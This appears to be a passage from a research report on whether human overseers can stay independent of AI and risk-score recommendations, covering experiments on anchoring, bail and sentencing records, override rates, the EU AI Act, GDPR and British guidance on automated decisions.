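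The trial also showed the reverse problem, in which clinicians' answers influenced the AI's. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. According to *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. All three of a clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when the clinician's answers were in the input, and in 3% when they were not. An agency that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the reviewer's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

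### First impressions followed by checking

Reviewers who write down a first impression may still check the AI's answer badly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this problem in scalable oversight, the attempt to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Participants answered two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In both studies, they first gave their own answer as a probability. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

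In the first study, 192 people then questioned a chatbot. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. In the second study, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received AI-written guidelines on what to check. Ten more people did the research without AI help.

| Study and condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
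| 1: own first answer | 55% |
| 1: after questioning the chatbot | 69% |
| 1: after reading arguments for both answers and questioning the chatbot | 73% |
| 2: AI answer, then online research | 74% |
| 2: AI answer and guidelines, then online research | 73% |
| 2: online research only (10 people) | 73% |

No group exceeded the AI's accuracy of 75%. Reading arguments for both sides did not reliably raise overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis suggested that it helped people when the AI was wrong. Participants who read both sides generally moved less toward the AI's answer, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. Like the warning about lawyers' motives in Hougham's experiment, the arguments seem to have made people more sceptical overall, which helps only when what they doubt is wrong.

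The guidelines did not help. In the first wave of the second study, people who had them did slightly worse than people who didn't (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave, in which participants could earn $15 for each correct answer. Experts judged only about 40% of the checks the guidelines suggested likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidelines might help.

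Most worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Participants may have taken each detail they confirmed as support for the AI's conclusion. But researching a plausible wrong answer can also turn up misleading evidence, and only ten people researched without the AI, which is too few to show how often that happened here.

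Those ten people do suggest that seeing the AI's answer may help weak reviewers and hold back strong ones. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone. Scores among people who saw the AI's answers clustered near 75%, as they would if most people usually adopted its answer.

Every participant in the study decided before seeing the AI output, so there was no comparison group to show whether deciding first helps. Their first answers were also close to guesses, so there was little independent judgement to protect. A benefits reviewer who knows her job should have more, provided that she reads the file before recording her initial decision.

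### Withholding some recommendations

An AI system can also give no recommendation on some files, as McLaughlin and Spiess proposed, so that reviewers must decide those alone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people then treat the advice they still receive, using 455 people making eight financial decisions.

In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants chose an option, saw any advice from the AI and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions the screen showed a notice that no advice was available. The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received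 advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Withholding advice made self-described experts more willing to accept advice later. Everyone else became slightly less willing, though that change could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' change to a lighter mental burden, since they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions.

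Another possible explanation is that experts grew tired of pointless disagreement. Each question had two equally good answers. On the two occasions when the other group got no advice, the group that always received advice was recommended a particular good answer, even if they had already chosen the other. If so, the lesson is to avoid bad interruptions rather than to add silences.

Accepting more advice was harmless in this experiment because the advice was always sound, but it could be dangerous in an office with a faulty system. A reviewer who believes that the system recommends a decision only when it is confident will find a wrong recommendation more convincing. Withholding recommendations on some files protects her judgement on those files, and the agency can also use them as an audit if it chooses them at random, but it may weaken her judgement on the files where she does see a recommendation.

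### Reviewing default judgments with AI

Hiding recommendations is hardest to justify when they help people find evidence they can check. A default judgment is a court's ruling for one side because the other did not respond, and in debt cases a court employee may be the only person who checks the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

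Worledge and colleagues then simulated the review with 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The students did half of the reviews without AI. For the rest, an AI assistant gave a recommendation on whether each of seven legal requirements was satisfied and cited supporting passages from the file.

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and spent 12.8 seconds less on each, about a quarter less time. When judging whether the date of the last payment was proven and recent enough for a lawsuit, students were 88% accurate with the assistant and 78% without it. The assistant alone was 87% accurate. Assisted students caught 94% of the requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for unassisted students, although only 18 reviews contained this defect.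 The time limit may have exaggerated the difference, because the website automatically marked unfinished requirements as satisfied, which penalised slower reviewers when a case was defective.

Students followed some wrong recommendations that unassisted students would have rejected, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The citations probably helped, because a student who doubted a payment date could check the cited page in less time than it would take to search 55 pages of documents. A reviewer who is given only a fraud score of 87 has no cited source to check.

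The simulation showed that good, checkable advice is better than none. It had no group that decided first and saw the recommendations afterwards, so it can't show when people should see the advice. It also provides little evidence about withdrawn recommendations, although a citation should make those easier to handle. If the agency announced that the assistant's conclusions were faulty, the reviewer could still read the cited page and judge it for herself.

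### One claim in three orders

Suppose a benefits reviewer would grant a claimant 20 hours of home care a week if she saw only the documents, and the AI recommends 12. If she sees the recommendation before deciding, it lowers her decision to 16. If she records her 20 before seeing the recommendation, she moves a quarter of the way toward it and grants 18.

The system's figure of 12 hours may be badly wrong because the system read someone else's record, and the claimant may need 21. Or the reviewer may have overlooked a report of new equipment that lets the claimant wash and dress alone, so he needs only 13.

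| Order | Hours granted | Error if he needs 21 | Error if he needs 13 | What remains if the agency withdraws the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 16 | 5 | 3 | No judgement made without it |
| Human first, revision allowed | 18 | 3 | 5 | The recorded 20 |
| Human only | 20 | 1 | 7 | Her decision stands |

Let *p* be the share of such disagreements in which the AI is the one that is wrong. The average errors are then

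AI first: 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*

human first: 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*

human only: 1*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 − 6*p*

All three average errors equal 4 hours when *p* is one half. Seeing the AI output first gives the smallest average error when *p* is lower, and never seeing it gives the smallest when *p* is higher. Letting the human answer first and then revise always gives an error in between. That error could be smaller if writing down an answer helped her tell good advice from bad, but the experiments so far give little sign that it does.

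The last column shows the main advantage of deciding first. When the technical team discovers that the 12 came from the wrong record, the agency can go back to the 20 that she recorded before she saw it. The 12 has no residual influence on that number, so she doesn't have to forget it or estimate how far it moved her. If she saw the AI's recommendation first, the agency can only ask her to imagine what she would have decided without it, or give the file to someone else.

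Having a reviewer decide before she sees the AI output works only if she takes that first answer seriously and the agency keeps it. A reviewer who knows that the AI's figure will appear on the next screen may enter a rough guess just to reach it. Her answer can also reflect habits she learned from the same system on earlier files, just as Vicente and Matute's participants kept habits they had learned from an AI after it was gone.

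### What deciding first costs

Deciding before seeing the AI output takes extra time, though perhaps not much. In the clinicians' trial, those who decided first spent 57 seconds more per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded six clinicians who had not followed the procedure.

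Deciding before seeing the AI output gives up more where the AI's main benefit is speed. The law students saved 12.8 seconds on each of seven requirements, or about 90 seconds a case. The Los Angeles court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year for manual review, so losing that saving would mean up to about 750 more hours of work a year. Court staff are much faster than the students, so their saving might be smaller. But a court that allows four minutes per case is unlikely to have staff do a full review before anyone opens the AI's version.

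If reviewers never see the output, the agency also loses accuracy wherever the AI is better than they are. For the last-payment requirement, that would mean about ten more mistakes per hundred reviews, each of which could let an invalid debt claim through or hold up a valid one. Independence isn't worth that many mistakes unless the agency has reason to expect serious or systematic errors from the AI. Letting reviewers see the output after they decide, and then revise their decisions, recovers some of the loss. The clinicians who decided first gained 7 points from seeing the AI's opinion afterwards.

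How much people gain from revising their first answer depends on whether they are willing to abandon it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 reasoning problems on which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that a person would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. If people at the bottom of the scale switched half the time, people at the top would switch about 10% of the time.

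Such people may have become attached to an answer because they had committed to it, or they may already have been inclined to trust themselves. The study can't show which, because everyone answered before seeing the AI. Liu and colleagues' peer reviewers revised their own scores without significant anchoring, but the faulty figure gave them a good excuse to change their minds. A benefits reviewer who sees only that the AI's answer differs from hers has to decide whether one of them made a mistake, and she may be slow to consider that she did.

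## Records of advisory systems in use

Almost none of the experiments so far led to a real claimant losing money or a real defendant going to jail. Courts and agencies that use risk scores keep records of decisions that had such consequences, made by officials who were formally free to depart from the recommendation. Courts sometimes rely on that freedom when they allow the scores, as Wisconsin's highest court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Researchers have used these records to study whether officials decide as they would have without the recommendation.

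A record contains only the decision an official made after seeing the score. To learn what the official would have done otherwise, researchers need a rule or an accident that gave similar cases different recommendations. Nobody told these officials to disregard the recommendations, so the records have no group D. At best, the records can show the difference between E and U, which is the influence an instruction to disregard would have to remove.

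### A recommendation added to an old score

In Kentucky in 2011, a court officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describe the case, and the judge would set bail in a few minutes. The officer rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high using a checklist covering matters such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. In June, the checklist stayed the same, but a new state law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants.

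*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it, with data on about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and the law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points. The rate hardly changed for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

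Some of the increase may have a different cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants who scored 13 on the checklist, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for defendants who scored 13 than for those who scored 14. Afterwards, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point difference estimates the recommendation's effect, and it falls to as little as 4.6 points after adjusting for judges who had not previously looked at the risk level. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail, so the recommendation made leniency 30% to 40% more likely.

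Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". The recommendation also affected decisions when it contained almost no information about risk. For people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, the rate of leniency rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright attributes the effect to blame. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistake is visible only if she is lenient and the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. After the law, she could point out that the legislature had recommended leniency. McLaughlin and Spiess modelled this kind of preference, in which a mistake is worse for the decision-maker when it goes against the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers further evidence for it. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations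 to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, although the election gave them no new information about defendants' risk.

Kentucky's judges may have followed the recommendation for a better reason than fear of blame. It was also a statement of policy, and a judge could think an elected legislature was entitled to ask for more leniency. A vendor's software has no such authority, so a fraud score might influence a benefits reviewer less, unless her managers treat the software's recommendations as policy.

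Albright counted how often judges required money, while a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms based on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia. These results don't necessarily conflict, because some defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway.

Albright also describes a study by David Hausman of American immigration officers, who decide whether to release people from detention. Their release rate halved after the agency removed recommendations to release. The agency changed the risk predictions at the same time, so the study, unlike the Kentucky data, cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations.

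### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing guidelines use a risk score to recommend alternatives to prison, such as probation, for low-risk drug and property offenders. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored as low risk.

Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University led a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Tulane's announcement, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by almost a month on average. The announcement does not explain why the researchers attribute these differences to the recommendations. Virginia also provides the score and the recommendation together, so the figures may reflect the influence of both.

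Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 26% when judges rejected it and chose incarceration. Prison may have made those offenders more likely to reoffend. But judges may also have imprisoned the people who seemed more dangerous than their scores suggested, and the higher rate would then be evidence that the judges were right about them.

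Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, offenders with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones. This may explain how the findings fit with Ho's results, since the scores could affect many individual sentences without changing total incarceration much.

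Judges were free to depart from the recommendations, and when the system recommended probation, they refused it more often for Black offenders. These offenders were 6% less likely than similar White offenders to receive an alternative punishment, and they served about a month longer on average.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges were to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. Each judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those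 to detain.

These overrides are hard to compare with the algorithm because a judge who releases few defendants will see less misconduct among them than an algorithm that releases many, even if she chooses badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they compared her results with those expected from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores.

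The researchers also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, and lenient judges released many of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detained. The researchers could therefore base their estimates on how those released defendants behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, raising misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges chose which recommendations to override no better than chance.

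This result gives officials a reason not to disregard recommendations. A judge in that city who wants fewer missed court dates and new arrests should usually follow the algorithm unless she has evidence that she is among the best tenth of judges. She can't easily tell from her experience whether she is, because the better and worse judges had served for similar lengths of time. They also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

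The two groups seem to have used information the algorithm lacked in different ways. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

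Whether a judge has good reason to follow a recommendation depends on the tool, however. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied a different bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a randomised trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions judges made alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail too readily. A judge in that trial would have had good grounds for overriding it.

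A system's good average record may also make reviewers resist a ban on an accurate score, but it does not justify using a score from another person's file.

### Wrong scores that screeners often resisted

The best evidence that officials can resist faulty scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. If the tool put any child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

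Some scores were wrong, mostly by small amounts, because database queries had returned zeros instead of the recorded values. The county discovered this only later. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

Screeners investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They seemed even better at disregarding scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have been labelled mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

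Screeners had heard or read the caller's allegations, and they could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct values. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all this probably helped, and they question whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

The wrong scores probably still influenced screeners. The size of that influence cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how often screeners would have investigated the wrongly labelled calls without the label. But before the tool arrived, they had investigated 58% of calls that would have deserved the label. The wrongly labelled calls were less risky than those, yet screeners investigated 57% of them. If they would otherwise have investigated 50%, for example, the false label added 7 points. The investigation rate for calls that deserved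 the label rose by 13 points after the tool arrived. The need to ask a supervisor may explain part of any remaining influence.

The evidence on scores that were too low also has a weakness. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from records that had sometimes changed since the call, for instance because officials had identified a different person as the suspected abuser. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated score, the tool would appear to have underestimated the calls that screeners chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes mattered less than the database fault. Still, the changes could help explain why screeners seemed much better at resisting scores that were too low than ones that were too high, which showed no clear pattern below the top of the scale.

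Screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong. A screener who always gave some weight to both the score and the rest of the file would depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, because the rest of the file conflicted with the wrong ones. The file is therefore a useful safeguard against a score that conflicts with it. It is less useful to the benefits reviewer, whose file contains an address gap that appears to confirm the faulty score of 87.

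Officials miscalculated some of the sentences recommended under Maryland's sentencing guidelines, and a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway and colleagues found that the mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Screeners seemed to lean the other way, towards investigating. Both groups may more easily reject errors that point towards the outcome they would regret more.

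### When judges ignore scores

Interviews help explain why officials use the same tool so differently. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes Dasha Pruss's work on judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending. Pruss emphasizes the organisation around the judges rather than personal distrust of algorithms. According to the summary, judges also follow recommendations inconsistently for different types of defendants.

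The Verge's *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* reports on interviews by Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University, who had expected a conflict between judges and technology but found something more complicated. The headline suggests that judges cite a score when it supports their decision and pass over it when it doesn't. If so, the record will contain many decisions that agree with the score but were not caused by it.

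Managers can also change how officials use a tool. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* describes a 2025 field study by Grimon and Mills in which child-protection workers made better decisions with algorithmic recommendations. Their managers encouraged them to discuss the tool in team meetings, and training taught them what information they had that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used only the family's background, so only the workers could consider the call itself.

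### What an override rate measures

An agency can most easily check its overseers by counting how often they override the system. That rate measures how often they disagree with the recommendation, but not how much it influences them, which is the difference between what they decided and what they would have decided without it.

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 100 recommendations to deny a claim, and the recommendations never push a reviewer towards approval.

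| Office | Denials without the recommendation | Denials with it | Override rate | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 96 | 4% | 1 |
| Second | 20 | 50 | 50% | 30 |

The system changed 30 of the second office's decisions, but an auditor who looked only at override rates would consider that office independent. The auditor would worry instead about the first office, where reviewers would have denied nearly all the claims the system recommended denying even without its advice.

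Judges can reject many recommendations and still be influenced by them. In Kentucky, judges required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it, although the recommendation had made them much more lenient. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. But their release rate was almost 14 percentage points lower at a new-crime score of 6, where the recommendation was to detain, than at 5, where it was to release. The higher score itself may account for some of that difference.

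Overseers can also override recommendations often because they are concerned about appearances, as in the image-concerns experiment described earlier. The override rate does not measure the quality of overrides, since the best and worst bail judges had similar rates.

An agency could make the match rate more useful by also running its system on files that reviewers decide without seeing the recommendations. If those decisions match the recommendations 90% of the time, a 91% match rate among reviewers who do see them is no cause for alarm. If they match only 60% of the time, a 91% rate means the system is probably changing many decisions. The two sets of files have to be comparable, which random assignment would ensure.

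### The case that judges do not over-rely

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They also see no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, noting that judges often override recommendations and that Virginia's judges used the scores less over time.

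A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment included 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them about 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. This is good evidence that the tool did not greatly change the court's accuracy, but weaker evidence about whether it influenced decisions, because a recommendation can improve some decisions and worsen others while leaving the error rate unchanged. The 70% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the other judges made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

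Other evidence in the review suggests larger effects. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, but it would lower a 50% incarceration rate to 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not cite Albright's Kentucky study, which found that the recommendation alone had a large effect.

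The evidence supports the narrower point that judges seldom follow these tools blindly. The tools could still have considerable influence on close cases, and the evidence doesn't show whether judges could remove that influence if told to.

Most of the tools in these records are also simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal-justice system in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board, and they discuss language models as a future possibility. A checklist gives a judge a number or a risk level, but a language model can also write an argument based on the details of the file. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that a conversation with a chatbot persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer. Officials who receive written arguments may therefore find it harder to stay independent than the judges in these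 records did, although they will also have more reasoning to check.

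## Rules and designs for advisory-only oversight

Legislators and courts often accept AI recommendations on the condition that a person remains free to reject them. Their rules focus much more on what that person is allowed to do than on whether a recommendation still influences someone who is trying to ignore it.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the overseer's state of mind. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, which covers high-risk systems, including those that help decide who receives public benefits. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, and to "remain aware" that people tend to rely on such outputs too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

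"Disregard" could mean two things. An overseer can disregard a recommendation in the sense that her software and her manager let her decide otherwise. Or she can disregard it by deciding as if she had never seen it. The article lists the word beside overriding, reversing and not using the system at all, so the legislators probably had the first sense in mind. A provider can meet that requirement with a well-designed screen, but no screen can guarantee that an overseer will disregard a recommendation in the second sense, which jurors and judges have struggled to do with evidence.

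Academic criteria for good oversight can leave the same gap. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a proposal by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognize a problem, is in control of her own actions (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and wants to do the job properly. The benefits reviewer whose technical team has withdrawn the fraud score of 87 can meet all four conditions, and the score may still affect how she reads the address gap. The third condition would rule this out only if it included control over influences she cannot notice.

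The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week before the deadline.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as benefits, hiring, education and courts | From 2 December 2027 |
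| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Either kind, if already in use before its date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

A public benefits office that introduced a fraud score in 2026 and never redesigned it would therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, only to support its development.

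The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce even when it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that awareness is an internal state, and that providers may treat the duty as one of notification, which a line on the screen about over-trusting AI would satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The evidence supports them, since in Vicente and Matute's best-controlled experiment a general warning removed only about a tenth of the AI's effect while the AI was on.

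They also find that the Act gives the duty to the wrong organisation, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider controls the interface, but the agency using the system controls workload and training, which also affect how much overseers rely on it. The Act requires the agency to choose competent, trained overseers, but that requirement doesn't mention automation bias. A provider worried about fines might also design its system to make overseers doubt its outputs. They could then overcorrect, harming the agency and the people it makes decisions about.

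### A limiting instruction for sentencing judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges see a risk score but restricted what they could use it for. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the tool's developer kept its method secret.

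The court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider a score when assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as the score does not determine the answer. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, for instance that the scores describe groups rather than individuals.

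This is a limiting instruction, and it is especially hard to follow because the permitted and forbidden uses are so close. A judge who concludes, partly because of the score, that an offender would be unsafe in the community has nearly decided to imprison him. Chief Justice Traynor objected that jurors in joint trials cannot use a confession against one defendant and ignore what it implies about the other. His objection applies here with little change.

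Requiring independent reasons is useful because a higher court can check them, but it cannot show that the score made no difference. The judge in Loomis later said that he would have given the same sentence without the score, which may well be true. But a judge who had been influenced by the score without noticing would sincerely say the same thing.

### When a score counts as the decision

Under European data protection law, it matters how much a human contributes to a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the article to an €825 million fine against Uber. An advisory-only design seems to avoid the restriction because a person makes the final decision.

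The EU's Court of Justice made the limits on automated decisions harder to avoid in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only produced a number and that the banks made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, had not formally decided anything.

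By this reasoning, a fraud score could legally count as a decision even though a reviewer signs each denial. The ruling rightly focuses on how much the score influences the outcome, but it gives no way to measure this. Near-perfect agreement between scores and refusals does not prove influence, though it is stronger evidence of influence in credit cases than in benefits cases, because lenders buy scores to learn things they do not already know.

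Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, new provisions have replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with broader permission, subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The safeguards apply to decisions that have "no meaningful human involvement", so organisations need to know what makes involvement meaningful. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses this in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

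According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the draft's criteria for human involvement include reviewing the case while the decision can still change, having the power to change it, and being trained to do so. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, adds that the involvement must be active, not token. It reports that recruiters often used tools they called "decision support" with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO explains that designing a hiring tool does not count as involvement, because the design work happens long before anyone decides on a particular applicant.

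These criteria can identify a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, but they are less useful for detecting an AI recommendation's influence on a careful reviewer. A trained reviewer with full authority could study every page of a file and still grant 16 hours of home care instead of 20 because she had seen a recommendation of 12.

Data Protection Report (2019) describes earlier, more specific British advice to give reviewers information that the AI does not consider, such as a job applicant's skills when the system counts only years of experience. Child-protection screeners in Allegheny County had this kind of information, which probably helped them depart from wrong scores. Such information would help less with an ambiguous detail like the address gap.

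### Why minimal review can still reassure people

Adding a human reviewer also makes decisions look fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this difference even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal.

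The researchers randomly described the judge's review to participants as either thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement of a seminar on an earlier stage of the work. White and conservative participants were fully reassured, but Black liberals were only partly reassured.

Chen and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. If one benefits office gives reviewers 20 minutes per file and another gives them 30 seconds, but the public considers both fair, the second office has little reason to pay for more review time. Its claimants may also be less likely to challenge their decisions, and challenges are one way an agency learns that its system is faulty.

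The participants judged decisions about other people, and someone who has just lost her own benefits may care more than they did about how long the reviewer spent. People may also reasonably value having a person to hold responsible, even one who did little. The experiments show that an agency cannot use the public's sense of fairness as evidence that its overseers are doing their job, but they do not show that agencies exploit the reassurance a reviewer provides.

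### Giving the decision to someone else

Wistrich and colleagues write that the best way to stop inadmissible information from influencing jurors is to shield them from it. Jury trials can do this because the judge examines disputed evidence and rules on it, and the jurors never hear what she excludes. A judge who sits alone has to both rule on the evidence and decide the case. In 1967, a federal court in Pennsylvania considered it impossible for a judge who had weighed a defendant's guilt to decide objectively whether his confession was voluntary.

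A judge who has tried to settle a lawsuit should leave the trial to a colleague, because using two judges restores the separation between settlement and trial.

An agency can divide its work in the same way. One official sees the AI output and handles questions about it, such as whether the system used the right record. Another decides the claim from the documents. If a reviewer has already seen a score that turns out to be wrong, the first official passes the file to a new reviewer who hasn't seen the score and so doesn't have to disregard it.

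The new reviewer needs a file with no trace of the fraud score. Besides deleting the score, the agency has to remove any notes in which the first reviewer called the address gap suspicious and any highlighting the software added to it. Reassignment can also reveal the score. If only files with falsely high scores come back for a second review, the new reviewer knows that the system scored every one of them high. The agency can prevent this by mixing in ordinary files.

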